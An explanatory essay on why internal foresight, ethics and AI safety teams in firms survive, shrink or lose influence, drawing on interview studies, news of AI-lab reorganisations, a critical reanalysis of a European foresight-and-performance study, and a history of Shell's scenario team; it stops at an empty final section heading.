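# Why internal foresight and risk teams survive or collapse inside commercial technology firms

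## What foresight and risk teams do, and what counts as survival

Corporate foresight is organised work inside a firm to detect outside change early, interpret it and prepare a response. A firm's risk team finds and assesses harm that the firm's products or decisions could cause, to the firm or to others. Oil companies, carmakers and banks have had staff doing one or both for decades. Large technology companies began hiring ethics staff in the late 2010s, and AI developers now have safety, policy and forecasting teams.

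Foresight and risk teams don't sell anything. They need money and access from executives who are responsible for revenue and launch dates, and who can shrink, move or close the teams. Some teams have lasted half a century, while others have disappeared within a year or two. The difference is hard to explain, partly because "survival" has several meanings, and a team can survive in one sense but not another.

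### Three kinds of team

A foresight unit studies markets, technology and politics outside the firm and writes for senior management. The usual example is the oil company Shell, which has had a scenario team since 1965. Scenarios are plausible stories of the future, and managers test a decision against all of them without choosing one as the forecast. A unit may also draw up technology roadmaps, or argue against current research projects, though few firms use one that way.

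*The Historical background of Corporate Foresight* (Rohrbeck, 2021) defines corporate foresight as spotting change, working out what it means for the firm, and triggering a response, a definition Rohrbeck takes from his earlier work with two colleagues. Many firms manage everything except the response. Rohrbeck attributes this to a shortage of attention, because top managers need to interpret the material but don't have time to look at it. A unit's analysts can therefore be right and early and still achieve nothing.

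Responsible-AI teams, also called ethics teams, try to get principles such as fairness into products. They mostly produce procedures. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who did this work and were building release processes, documentation and reusable technical tools. A fairness toolkit, for instance, is software that shows how well a model works for different demographic groups. Product managers and engineers receive this work and want to know what to do with it. One of the 25 people interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) said that when he recommended such toolkits to engineers, they asked him what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often there was no clear answer, in law or anywhere else.

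AI developers divide this work differently. Safety teams test models for dangerous abilities and design safeguards, policy teams develop the company's positions on regulation and argue for them with governments, and forecasting teams estimate how fast AI will improve. In March 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, moved three of its research teams into a new Anthropic Institute under its co-founder Jack Clark and added new work on forecasting AI progress. The Decoder reported a staff of around 30. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one of the three teams, the Frontier Red Team, had used Claude to scan the Firefox browser's code for vulnerabilities and then tested whether the model could work out how to exploit them by itself. Another had studied when workers let AI agents do tasks entirely on their own.

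In its announcement, Anthropic promised that the Institute would report candidly to the public and that what its staff learned would inform how the company acts. Anyone can check the reports, but it is much harder for outsiders to see whether the company acts on them. The same is true of most of the cases at other firms.

### Unit survival, function survival and influence

*Unit survival* means the team still exists as a named group with a head and a budget. *Function survival* means somebody in the firm still does the team's work. *Influence* means the firm decides differently because of what the team found.

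In August 2026, OpenAI denied a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. By the newspaper's account, then, OpenAI closed the unit but kept its function. Early that August, after the reported break-up, OpenAI delayed the release of its next model because the model's cyber abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. Risk assessment was therefore still affecting releases, though OpenAI has not said who made the decision.

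Embedding specialists, which means moving them out of a separate team and into the groups they advise, may or may not weaken their work. It puts the analysis next to the engineering, whereas a central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them. The drawback, as TNW points out, is that no single team has a full view of the risks any more, and the people who assess a risk now sit with colleagues who want to ship.

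In the opposite case, a team has unit survival but no influence. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company, whom they call Siva. The company's fairness team had no influence on his products, and he had never consulted it. He told them that small teams could not keep auditing every product, and that fairness issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had, however, publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

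A team may be busy and have routine procedures yet change little. Ahlawat and colleagues found in interviews that ethics staff often made their processes standard but had little effect on product direction. The staff had no authority over products. They were most persuasive when they could present a concern as a matter of legal compliance or product quality, and had few arguments for a concern that was neither.

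Outsiders can look for several signs, none of them conclusive.

| Sign | What it bears on | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount and budget | Unit survival | A firm can fund a team in full and ignore it |
| Reporting line | Unit survival and influence | A powerful boss may have other priorities |
| Access to unreleased products, incident reports and launch plans | Function survival | Staff may see a problem and have no means of stopping it |
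| Gate authority: a formal right to stop, delay or attach conditions to a launch | Influence | A right that nobody uses may mean safe products or timid staff |
| Decisions changed | Influence | Firms seldom publish them, and another cause may explain the change |

The reporting line matters because it usually leads to the team's sponsor, the senior executive whose support gives it a budget and access. In its September 2026 reorganisation, Google planned to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and into global affairs, closer to the staff who handle lobbying and public policy. An observer who tracked only headcount would learn almost nothing about this change. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described internal concern that the team would lose independence and some of its ability to spot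 risks in new models.

Most firms have not written down who holds gate authority, although doing so should make it the easiest sign to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve AI developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. These frameworks are published rules that tie levels of model capability to required tests and safeguards. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve developers scored 0% on involving internal audit. It was also unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Stelling and colleagues stress that they scored documents, and practice may differ. A company could have a strong risk officer whom its framework never mentions, or a written veto that no one would dare to use.

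There is little hard data on how often these teams change decisions, and it is easy to misread. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms reported having made recommendations that were not implemented. A single ignored recommendation in a career would put an auditor in that 80%, so the figure doesn't show how much of auditors' advice firms follow.

### Why the benefit is hard to see

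A firm pays for a foresight or risk team out of this year's budget, but any benefit comes later and is often a problem avoided.

An example with invented numbers shows how bad this can get. Suppose a team costs $20 million a year. Without it, the firm runs a 5% chance each year of losing $2 billion; with it, the chance is 3%. The team then saves, on average,

(0.05 − 0.03) × $2 billion = $40 million a year,

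or twice what it costs. The firm should keep it.

Suppose a manager judges the team on its first three years, and each year's risk is independent of the others. The chance of three years without a loss is 0.97³, or about 91%, with the team and 0.95³, or about 86%, without it, so the manager will very probably see no losses either way. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the team works as described or does nothing should, after three years without a loss, be about 52% confident that it works. Reaching two-to-one odds in its favour would take about 33 loss-free years. A single loss in that time would count against the team about as heavily as 25 loss-free years count for it, even though nobody claimed that it could prevent every loss.

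A manager who closes the team saves $60 million over the same three years and has an 86% chance of avoiding a loss in that time. Closing the team has an expected cost of $120 million, but usually no loss occurs while the manager is still in the job.

People can use the same arithmetic to defend a useless team, because nobody in a real firm knows the probabilities that the example takes as given. The team might cut the probability from 5% to 3%, or only to 4.9%, in which case it would save $2 million a year and cost $20 million. An executive who doubts the team's value isn't necessarily short-sighted.

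*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001), whose title quotes an engineer at a car company, describes a milder form of this problem, drawing on over a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil. A factory that skips maintenance produces more at first because its machines take a while to wear out, while one that spends time on prevention produces less at first and more later. Managers under pressure choose the quick gain and then draw the wrong lesson from it. In one illustration, a manager needs six more hours of productive work a week from each employee and pushes everyone harder. Two of the hours come from extra effort, and four come from quietly dropping training and improvement work. The manager sees all six and concludes that the pressure was three times as effective as it was. Firms also promote people who rescue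 failing projects, so the executives who later judge prevention work have often built their careers on handling crises.

Repenning and Sterman wrote about production and engineering, and applying their argument to risk teams probably understates the difficulty. A neglected machine eventually breaks down, and somebody may connect the breakdown with the neglect, but a disaster with a 3% or 5% chance of happening each year may not happen during anyone's tenure.

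Staff at technology firms encounter this when they are asked for proof. A doctoral student who had interned at a large company that depended on user engagement told Ali and colleagues that his job was to show that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. To do that, he needed evidence of losses that had not yet occurred. He saw no good enough evidence during his internship, and without it the company continued by default to favour products that raised engagement.

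### Decoupling

Firms set up these teams even though their benefits are hard to see. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) offered one explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They separated an organisation's formal structure, meaning its offices, departments and programmes, from the work people do each day, and argued that organisations adopt many parts of that structure because society regards them as proper. A research department, or a safety programme once safety has become a public issue, earns an organisation legitimacy, which brings in resources whether or not the department or programme is useful.

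Such structures can get in the way of efficient work, but an organisation that refuses to adopt them, or openly admits that they don't fit, loses support. Meyer and Rowan proposed that the organisation keeps the structure and lets the work go on without it, which they called decoupling. In a technology firm, this means keeping a unit or a policy for appearance while people make decisions without it.

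They also described how decoupling looks from the inside. Goals become vague, and people stop collecting data on results. Hospitals, for example, count treatments and try to ignore cure rates. Managers keep inspection to a minimum because it might reveal the gap between formal policy and actual work. By analogy, a company that counts completed ethics reviews but not the launches they changed would fit this description.

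A team may therefore survive *because* it has no influence, since it obstructs nobody while still reassuring regulators, customers and recruits. This protection presumably lasts only as long as outsiders care about the subject. Once they lose interest, a firm under cost pressure has little reason to keep paying for a symbolic team.

Decoupling doesn't require bad faith, and Meyer and Rowan were explicit that the people involved are usually sincere and often work hard to make things come out right informally. Decoupling can also start from below, according to *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), when staff with poorly defined roles and too few resources make ethical decisions under uncertainty, or when several teams share a responsibility and each assumes that another has it. The interviews by Ali and colleagues are also evidence against the cruder charge of "ethics washing", because ethics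 workers did get products changed, though inconsistently, through personal relationships and persuasion. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, then broke up those relationships.

Meyer and Rowan drew many of their examples from schools, hospitals and public services, where output is hard to judge. Their theory seems to fit a technology company's risk team better than the company itself, because customers quickly judge the company's products but not the team's work.

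### Which cases become public

Most of what outsiders know about these teams comes from when something went wrong. In February 2026, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left their jobs within about a week, and *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) covered the departures for Scripps News, an American broadcaster. Reporters have nothing to write about when a team gets a launch changed early in the design without an argument, or when a team declines slowly, keeping its name while posts go unfilled and its head is no longer invited to launch meetings.

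A list of closures can't give a closure rate without the total number of teams that existed. Ten closures would be a rate of about 83% if there had been twelve teams, but only 5% if there had been two hundred. There seems to be no public register of foresight and risk teams that would provide the total.

Interview studies are also subject to selection bias. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, and many of those who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. It is hard to tell which way this biases the results. People with the worst experiences may be bound by the strictest agreements, but contented staff may see no reason to spend an hour talking to a researcher.

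Success stories need the same caution. Rohrbeck's history of corporate foresight appears on the website of a consultancy that bears his name and sells foresight work, and it lists firms that adopted scenarios but none that gave them up. It is better to choose firms before anyone knows how they will fare, and then follow them. Researchers did this with 83 European firms between 2008 and 2015, scoring each on its *future preparedness*, or how well its foresight practices matched the need its environment created.

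## Eighty-three European firms followed from 2008 to 2015

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, compared what managers at these firms reported about their foresight practices in autumn 2008 with the firms' financial performance in 2015. They measured the practices only once and looked up the finances later, so "followed" slightly overstates what they did.

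The study targeted multinational European firms with revenue above €100 million that already practised corporate foresight, so it can't compare firms that do foresight with firms that don't. Of the 467 firms invited, 135 took part. Removing 52 incomplete or inconsistent questionnaires left 83 firms. Profit figures were found for 70 of these. Only 42 of the 70, or 9% of the firms invited, were listed on a stock exchange and so had a market value to compare.

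### Scoring practices against need

Rohrbeck and Kum didn't assume that more foresight is always better. They note that fast reflexes help more in table tennis than in chess, and that a firm in a quiet market may similarly need very little foresight. They therefore measured *future preparedness* by comparing two scores.

One measure is maturity, meaning how developed the firm's practices are. A manager rated 35 statements from 1 to 5. Fourteen were about perceiving (noticing change), nine about prospecting (working out what it means) and twelve about probing (trying out a response, and having links to departments that could act). Each group's average became a level: below 2 was level 1, 2 to just under 3 was level 2, 3 to just under 4 was level 3, and 4 or more was level 4. The firm's maturity was the lowest of its three levels, on the principle that the weakest area limits the whole.

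The other score measures need. Four questions covered the complexity of the firm's environment, such as how many competitors it had, and six covered its volatility, such as how predictable technological change was. Rohrbeck and Kum converted the two averages to levels in the same way but took the *higher* one.

A firm is vigilant if its maturity equals its need and neurotic if its maturity is higher. It is vulnerable if its maturity is one level below its need, and in danger if the gap is two or more levels.

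Take an invented maker of hearing aids, whose manager gives these answers:

| Group of questions | Total points | Average | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving (14) | 50 | 3.57 | 3 |
| Prospecting (9) | 26 | 2.89 | 2 |
| Probing (12) | 39 | 3.25 | 3 |
| Complexity (4) | 10 | 2.50 | 2 |
| Volatility (6) | 21 | 3.50 | 3 |

Maturity is the lowest of 3, 2 and 3, which is 2. Need is the higher of 2 and 3, which is 3. The firm's maturity is one level below its need, so it is vulnerable.

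If the manager had given one more point to a single prospecting statement, such as the one about whether people frequently challenge basic assumptions, the average would have been 27/9 = 3, maturity would have risen to level 3, and the firm would have been classed as vigilant. The original answers would also have made it vigilant if the study had averaged the levels' underlying scores instead of taking the lowest and the highest. The study's rules make firms more likely to be classed as underprepared.

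A vigilant firm doesn't necessarily do much foresight, either. In 2008, 36% of the firms were vigilant, but only 29% had reached maturity level 3 or 4. So at least about six of the vigilant firms must have had modest practices, which were enough because they didn't need much foresight.

### Where "33%" and "200%" come from

In 2008, 36% of the firms were vigilant, 16% were neurotic and 48% fell short of their need. Rohrbeck and Kum ranked firms by profitability within each industry, calling the top fifth outperformers and the bottom fifth underperformers. Firms that had been vigilant in 2008 made up 63% of the outperformers in 2015 and 24% of the underperformers. None of the outperformers had been neurotic or in danger.

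Of the vigilant firms, 40% moved to a higher group, 55% stayed in the same group and 5% moved to a lower one. Only 9% of the other firms moved up.

The famous numbers come from simple averages for each class. The paper gives most of them, and Rohrbeck (2018), in *Corporate Foresight*, a set of lecture slides, shows the rest:

| Class in 2008 | Profitability in 2015 | Growth in market value, 2008–2015 |
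|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | 16% | 75% |
| Neurotic | 10% | −6% |
| Vulnerable | 10% | 38% |
| In danger | 9% | −1% |
| All firms | 12% | 25% |

Profitability here means earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The vigilant firms' profitability was 16%, which is four percentage points, or 33%, above the average of 12%. Their market value grew by 75%, which is 200% more than the average growth of 25%.

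Both calculations are correct, but the second makes the gap sound larger than it is. Two firms worth €1 billion each in 2008, growing at these rates, would be worth €1.75 billion and €1.25 billion in 2015. The first would be 40% bigger, having grown roughly 8.3% a year against 3.2%. *The ROI of Strategic Foresight*, a blog post by Futures Platform, which sells foresight software, turned the figure into "200% higher market capitalisation", which would make the vigilant firm three times as big as the other. Even *Making Organisations FIT to Drive Desirable Futures* (Rohrbeck and Ram, 2019) at one point applied the 33% to market value instead of profit. *Corporate foresight improves company performance* (Schrøder, 2018), a university press release, reported Rohrbeck as saying that the results also applied to Danish companies of all sizes, although the study excluded firms with revenue below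 €100 million.

The table also shows a rarely quoted result: vulnerable firms, which had less foresight than they needed, grew faster than the average firm. Neurotic firms, which had more than they needed, did worst. Rohrbeck and Kum suggest that neurotic firms may fail to carry out new plans or lack persistence. The figures don't support enlarging a foresight team for its own sake.

### In 2008 the successful firms were less prepared

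Good management could have produced both the foresight and the profits. To check, Rohrbeck and Kum compared preparedness with performance in 2008 alone. If good management explained both, the firms that outperformed in 2008 should have been better prepared than the underperformers, but they were less well prepared.

Rohrbeck and Kum call this finding odd and offer an explanation they label speculation. They cite research showing that firms spend more on research and development when they expect returns to fall short of their hopes, and less when things are going well. By analogy, a successful firm doesn't feel the need to prepare even when it should.

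Other research on how firms respond to disappointing results makes this plausible. Organisation theorists have argued since the 1960s that a firm starts looking for solutions when its performance falls below its target. Keil, Syrigos and colleagues found in *(In)Consistent Performance Feedback and the Locus of Search* (2023) that drug companies below target on their primary goal were more likely to search far from what they already knew. Rohrbeck has since grown more confident of the point. His personal list of reasons why firms are unprepared, in *Institutionalizing Strategic Foresight* (2024), begins with great performance and growth.

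Financial pressure is second on that list, and it leads firms to cut whatever they can do without. Foresight may therefore get less attention when a firm is successful and less money when it is in serious trouble. Kuusela (2017) found a similar pattern in how firms buy and sell businesses. Firms slightly below target tended to make acquisitions, while those far below tended to sell businesses to free up resources.

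A foresight team in a booming firm would probably keep its budget, because closing it would save very little. But it would have little influence, because executives would see little reason to change a plan that was working. Good years would also look like evidence that the firm had never needed the team, much as an avoided loss does. The team's best chance of influence would come if growth slowed a little, when executives might start asking it questions. If growth collapsed, they might close the team before it had a chance to advise them.

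One comparison is weak support for that conclusion, and it has other possible explanations. Foresight in this study included prototypes, pilot projects and investments in start-ups, which cost money now and may pay off later. A firm that skipped them might have had higher profits in 2008 because it was less prepared. Rohrbeck and Ram allow for this when they write that less prepared firms may be better at maximising short-term profits. That would explain the comparison without complacency. Managers who neglect the future would get good results for a while, like the factory managers who skip maintenance, and those results would protect them from criticism.

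It is also unclear whether weaker practices or greater need produced the reversal. Preparedness compares a firm's foresight practices with its need for foresight, so either could have lowered the outperformers' scores. The paper's explanation requires weaker practices. It also concerns a single firm losing interest in foresight as its profits rise, but the evidence comes from comparing different firms in the same year.

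One bias in the questionnaire does strengthen the finding. The questions about need included one on how strongly major changes had affected the company in the past three years. Struggling firms would presumably score high on it, which would raise their measured need and make them look less prepared, but they still came out better prepared.

### How far the results can be trusted

Rohrbeck and Kum didn't run statistical tests on these differences. They treated any difference above 15% as significant, which they said was in line with other descriptive studies. A fixed threshold doesn't adjust for the number of firms in each group, and these groups were small.

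The paper lists ten vigilant firms that were outperformers in 2015, so the 63% is probably 10 of 16, and the 24% fits 4 of 17. If those counts are right, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. This means that if preparedness had nothing to do with performance, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 times in 100. But the p-value would rise to about 0.08 if one of the ten vigilant outperformers were moved to another class, and the hearing-aid firm shows that one point on one question can change a firm's class.

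The movement between groups is weaker evidence than it looks because about ten vigilant firms, a third of the total, had dropped out of the comparison. The vigilant group originally had 30 firms, 36% of the 83. In the comparison, one firm was 5% of the group, so only 20 remained, of which eight moved up. If some of the missing firms had failed or been bought, the results for the remaining firms would look better than those for the whole group.

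Starting positions also affected the result, because an outperformer couldn't rise and an underperformer couldn't fall. The better-prepared firms were doing worse in 2008, so they had more room to improve, and some would have improved through luck alone as an unusually bad year gave way to a normal one. This can't easily explain the whole result, because luck evening out would bring the vigilant firms back towards the average, and six of the ten vigilant outperformers had risen to the top from lower positions.

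It is a bigger problem for the 200% figure. The starting year was 2008, when share prices crashed, and a firm that was struggling then may have been recovering from an especially low market value. The group of vigilant firms is also small. Given the averages for the other classes, it can have included at most 16 of the 42 firms with market values, and probably fewer. In a group of 16, one firm whose value had grown by 400% would add 25 percentage points to the average.

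The 33% figure pools firms from different industries, even though the rankings had kept industries apart. Telecoms companies normally report far higher earnings before depreciation than retailers do, so a class with more telecoms companies would look more profitable regardless of its foresight.

Rohrbeck and Kum didn't control for past performance, research spending, investment or ownership, and they recommend that a larger study do so. They also looked at individual firms for signs of how foresight had helped, and found, for example, that a carmaker with scouting teams in Silicon Valley and Asia had launched models for young drivers. But they chose only firms that fitted the prediction, either vigilant ones that had reached or stayed at the top or underprepared ones that had ended at the bottom, so a vigilant firm that foresaw the wrong thing and lost money would be left out.

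Both authors also had a professional interest in the answer. In 2014, about three years before they submitted the paper, Rohrbeck co-founded Rohrbeck Heger, a consultancy that measures clients' foresight against industry standards. His biography in the paper mentions his earlier jobs at Volkswagen and Deutsche Telekom but not the consultancy. Kum was a manager at Deloitte, where he advised companies on trend scouting and scenarios. None of this makes the results wrong, and the reversal was awkward for two advocates of foresight to publish. However, the data are proprietary, so sceptics can't simply rerun the analysis. EDHEC Business School's *Global Future FITness Study 2023* (2023), a leaflet recruiting companies for a new survey, used "+33%" and "+200%" as selling points.

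The study is decent evidence that firms whose foresight practices fitted their circumstances in 2008 were more likely to lead their industries in 2015, but it does not reliably show how large the benefit was or that foresight caused it.

The study also provides little evidence about teams. The questionnaire covered whether foresight was continuous and whether it had links to strategy, research and marketing, which comes close to measuring function survival. It did not cover whether the firm had a named unit with a budget, or whether foresight had changed any decision. A firm could have closed its foresight unit in 2009 and still been counted as vigilant in the 2015 results.

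### Later surveys

Nobody seems to have repeated the seven-year comparison. Rohrbeck's 2024 overview of his research programme lists several surveys but only one longitudinal study, the original. Other evidence also links foresight to better performance, but it is weaker. *Managers' foresight matters* found a moderate link between managers' foresight and firm performance in the Swedish programming industry. Backler and Iny (2026), who work at a research arm of the Boston Consulting Group, surveyed executives at 500 organisations and reported that moving from standard to more advanced foresight was associated with a 5% gain in financial performance. Both the foresight and performance data came from the executives themselves, and the gain was still far below the original study's 33%. *The impact of strategic foresight on innovation* (2025), a review of 46 articles, described the research on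 foresight and innovation as inconsistent and said that this research did not explain how one leads to the other.

The share of firms that counted as prepared in Rohrbeck's surveys was 36% in 2008, 25% of 200 firms in the survey he presented in 2018, and fewer than one in five of 209 firms in preliminary results from 2023. These figures don't establish a decline, because the criteria changed. By 2018 Rohrbeck had added the hostility of the market and the firm's strategic ambition to his measure of how much foresight a firm needs. The 2023 version had five levels of maturity instead of four, and it classed a firm as vulnerable if it fell more than 1.5 levels short in any one of six capabilities. Rohrbeck believes that firms had built up their foresight in the preceding years.

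Surveys that ask only whether firms practise foresight report much higher rates. Schwarz, Wach and colleagues (2023), in *The world's top companies are using strategic foresight. You should too*, put the share of top organisations using it at as much as 90%. The gap between 90% and fewer than one in five is mostly due to different definitions, since a firm can use foresight methods and still have less foresight than it needs.

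How regularly firms practise foresight is more informative. *By using strategic foresight, leaders are staying focused on opportunity* (Schwarz and Wach, 2023) covered 400 companies in the United States and Europe with at least 10,000 employees each. Only 39% had practised foresight continuously over the previous year. The share was highest among carmakers (56%), perhaps because a new model takes years to develop, and lowest among finance and insurance firms (22%).

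The same survey gave executives a list of 14 possible benefits of foresight. Spotting new competitors and potential partners ranked in the top five, while anticipating global risks and disruptions was not in the top ten. Executives apparently value foresight as a way to find business, so a team that mainly produces warnings has to win support from people who wanted something else.

In a 2025 survey of 400 senior executives at Forbes Global 2000 companies, 42% said that their firm had a dedicated foresight unit with its own staff and budget. Another 36% placed the work inside existing departments, where it competes with other tasks, as Schwarz and Kleine point out in *Why companies must change their approach to corporate foresight*. Foresight fed into goal setting at 81% of the firms but into adaptive, long-term strategic planning at only 43%, and just 1.2% planned more than ten years ahead.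 Almost all respondents (98%) agreed that foresight was effective for understanding customer needs, so their answers to that question can't be used to distinguish useful teams from useless ones.

The 42% figure is the closest available to a count of units, but it covers only very large firms and relies on what executives chose to report. Calculating a survival rate would require checking the same firms some years later to see which units still existed.

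## Shell's scenario team since 1965

In 1965 Shell began two attempts to plan further ahead. One was the Unified Planning Machinery, a computer system that projected the company's cash flow over six years. The other was Long-Term Studies, a job for one man. Jimmy Davidson, the head of economics and planning for Shell's exploration and production division, asked an experienced colleague, Ted Newland, to start it. Newland later recalled that he got a cubicle on the 18th floor of the London headquarters and almost no guidance about what anyone wanted from him.

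Shell shut down the computer system in the early 1970s. Its six-year forecasts were often wrong, and the company was making commitments that lasted much longer. Meanwhile, Newland's job grew into the scenario team. Much of what outsiders know about the team's early years comes from insiders. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) draws on interviews with almost every surviving member of the team and with current and former top executives. Angela Wilkinson had spent nearly a decade on the team, and Roland Kupers had been a Shell executive. They are sympathetic to the practice, but they report that Shell came close to ending it at least three times.

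Newland's job was probably safe at first because it cost so little and because Davidson, the sponsor who had created it, was rising within the company. Keith Mackrell, who later coordinated planning at Shell, recalls in *A Unique Legacy*, a chapter of the history that Wilkinson and Kupers published in 2014, that the company's economists and planners completely resisted scenarios in 1967 and thought them artificial. Davidson became head of planning for the whole group that year, so many of the objectors presumably now worked for him.

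Scenarios also had the advantage of being harder to prove wrong than computer forecasts. Managers could compare a forecast of cash flow for 1969 with the actual figure, but a scenario described only one of several possible futures. This made the team harder to discredit than the computer system, but also made the team's value harder to prove.

### The oil embargo of 1973

Newland and a colleague, Henk Alkema, sent senior executives their first oil-price scenarios in mid-1971. Around then, Davidson brought in Pierre Wack, the head of planning at Shell's French company, to get those executives to pay attention. Wack, a former magazine editor, presented the future as stories. In September 1972 he described six of them in a three-hour talk. In some, oil-producing countries limited production to suit their own interests, although oil companies had always assumed output would keep rising.

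In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an embargo on Western countries, and the price of crude oil rose from around $2.50 to $11 a barrel within weeks. After that, nobody at Shell questioned the scenarios' relevance. In a book celebrating 40 years of scenarios, Shell (2013) said it had gained billions of dollars by selling refineries and installations or deciding not to replace them.

The team identified the right mechanism but underestimated the price. Michael Jefferson joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974 and worked on the scenarios for five years. Jefferson (2022) goes back to the original documents in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. A planning paper of January 1971 included no price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Two years later, the highest price in the scenarios was $6.15, a little over half of what oil would cost within about a year.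 Jefferson says he had guessed $10 to $12 when Shell's chairman asked him, but his own account is the only evidence for this.

Wilkinson and Kupers write that they have no solid examples of Shell anticipating events, including the oil crises of the 1970s, better than other companies did. Shell may still have reacted faster because its managing directors had already discussed something similar, which is the benefit the team claimed. When colleagues congratulated the planners on their forecast, one of them replied, "We're not forecasters. We're your 'personal trainers.'" But the executives were impressed by what looked like a correct forecast, and the team's standing for the next few years came from that.

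The early scenarios also led Shell into an expensive mistake in nuclear power. Higher oil prices were expected to make coal and nuclear power more attractive, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which was developing a gas-cooled nuclear reactor. By 1981 Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and its partner bought it out. Davidson later said that the work of Newland and his colleagues had "resulted directly" in the investments in coal and nuclear power. This is some of the clearest evidence that the early team had influence.

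### Why managers stopped listening

The reputation the team won in 1973 lasted less than a decade. In the 1980s Shell's top managers largely ignored the team's scenarios of global growth and shifting power. Wilkinson and Kupers relay two explanations: the planners had not listened to executives' concerns, and they wrote too much about the world in general and too little about energy and Shell.

*Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), a history based on Wack's papers at Oxford, describes a rift between the planners and management over substance. By the 1980s the planners thought that the dependence on cheap fossil fuels was ending and that the industry had not come through the oil crises successfully. The difference between these explanations matters because a team can fix irrelevance by talking to executives more often, but if executives understand the message and dislike it, more conversation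 may only teach the team to soften it.

Jefferson blames the team's leaders, who he says ignored warnings from their own staff. In March 1976 he began to suspect that opposition would eventually bring down the Shah of Iran. Only one other team member agreed, although a June 1978 scenario book mentioned a possible coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia. The Shah fell early in 1979. Jefferson calls Wack and Newland "incorrigible optimists" and says they also failed to prepare soon enough for the later collapse in oil prices. He took part in this argument and, by his own account, was right, so his version needs some caution. He does quote an email from Davidson, who agreed that Wack was a wonderful presenter but said that others had done the research and much of the thinking.

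The team's first serious threat of closure came just after Wack retired, so his skill as a presenter may have made the team more fragile. The fullest account of the threat is in the *Conclusion* to the 2014 history. Lo van Wachem, who came to chair the committee of managing directors that ran Shell, told Arie de Geus, the head of planning, to bring the work closer to the business. The team, led by Kees van der Heijden, asked de Geus to give them six months to convince him that scenarios were useful. A review then found that Shell had failed to act on the scenarios because of how the managing directors engaged with them, not because the scenarios were poor, and de Geus agreed.

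Van Wachem became a firm supporter of the team for a different reason. According to de Geus, he changed his mind after someone showed him a review claiming that the scenarios had helped Shell anticipate "lighter" barrels before its competitors did, apparently meaning a market shift towards lighter oil products such as petrol. The team therefore owed its survival to a claim that its scenarios had given Shell an advantage over competitors, but Wilkinson and Kupers found no solid examples of such an advantage.

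The dates in this story are hard to reconcile. Wack retired in the early 1980s, but van der Heijden didn't take charge of the team until 1988. Either the threat lasted for years or people are remembering separate episodes as one. The other two occasions are harder to trace, so it's unclear whether a single executive rescued the team each time.

### Making the scenarios relevant

Van der Heijden's main fix was to interview Shell's leaders about their worries, hopes and uncertainties before writing anything. His successor, Joseph Jaworski, conducted more than 100 of these interviews, each three or four hours long, in his first six months.

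The team also cut the number of scenarios. In the early years it produced six or seven at a time, which was too many to remember. It then produced three, which tempted managers to treat the middle one as the forecast. From 1989 it usually wrote two.

The scenarios also became more quantitative. Wack had disliked computer models, but Shell is full of engineers. Deanne Julius, its chief economist in the mid-1990s, said that engineers tended to regard people who couldn't quantify their ideas as mystics who were interesting at best. For the long-term scenarios of 2007, the team built a model of the entire world energy market. The basic assumptions of large models are hard to change, and within a few years this one didn't fit the financial crisis, the American shale-gas boom or Germany's faster move to renewable energy. But the team had already used the model to trace the effects of a deep recession,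 so it could present credible recession scenarios to Shell's executive committee within days of the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008.

Connecting the scenarios to decisions was probably the most important change. Napier Collyns, who worked with Wack, recalled that Shell had forbidden Wack to work on strategy. By the early 1990s, Shell used the team's global scenarios as the starting point for scenarios about a country or a line of business, and used those as the starting point for scenarios about single investments. *Integrating scenarios into strategic planning at Royal Dutch/Shell* (Schoemaker and van der Heijden, 1992) described new methods for making scenarios more meaningful to the managers who ran Shell's businesses, and steps to bring what those businesses learned into group planning. When Jeremy Bentham took over in 2006, he was responsible for strategy and business development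 as well as scenarios. *The Essence of the Shell Art*, another chapter of the 2014 history, attributes the value of scenarios to such links rather than to the quality of the scenarios.

Each of these repairs made the scenarios more relevant to executives but risked making them less challenging. An interview reveals what an executive already worries about, but a foresight team is most valuable when it raises something the executive has not thought of. Wack compared the problem to feeding a goldfish, where the bread has to be in front of the fish but within its reach.

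Two episodes show that the scenarios executives find relevant may not be the ones that challenge their thinking. Jefferson's suspicion about Iran was early and important, but hardly anyone took it up. The executive committee gave the 2008 recession scenarios an immediate hearing, but by then the crisis was widely known. Wilkinson and Kupers report that after the interviews began, Shell's leaders rarely dismissed a scenario as irrelevant or too dangerous to share, though they sometimes asked for a rewrite. This could equally mean that the team had learned to present uncomfortable ideas well or that its ideas had become more comfortable.

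Shell's structure also helped the team. Until 2005 the company had two parent companies, two headquarters and no chief executive. Its country businesses were highly independent, and its managing directors worked by consensus. Scenarios let the directors discuss difficult subjects without having to take sides, so the team was useful even when it changed no particular decision. Once Shell had a chief executive and a stronger focus on shareholder returns, the scenarios dealt more with energy and less with society.

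### Shell in Russia, 1994 to 2016

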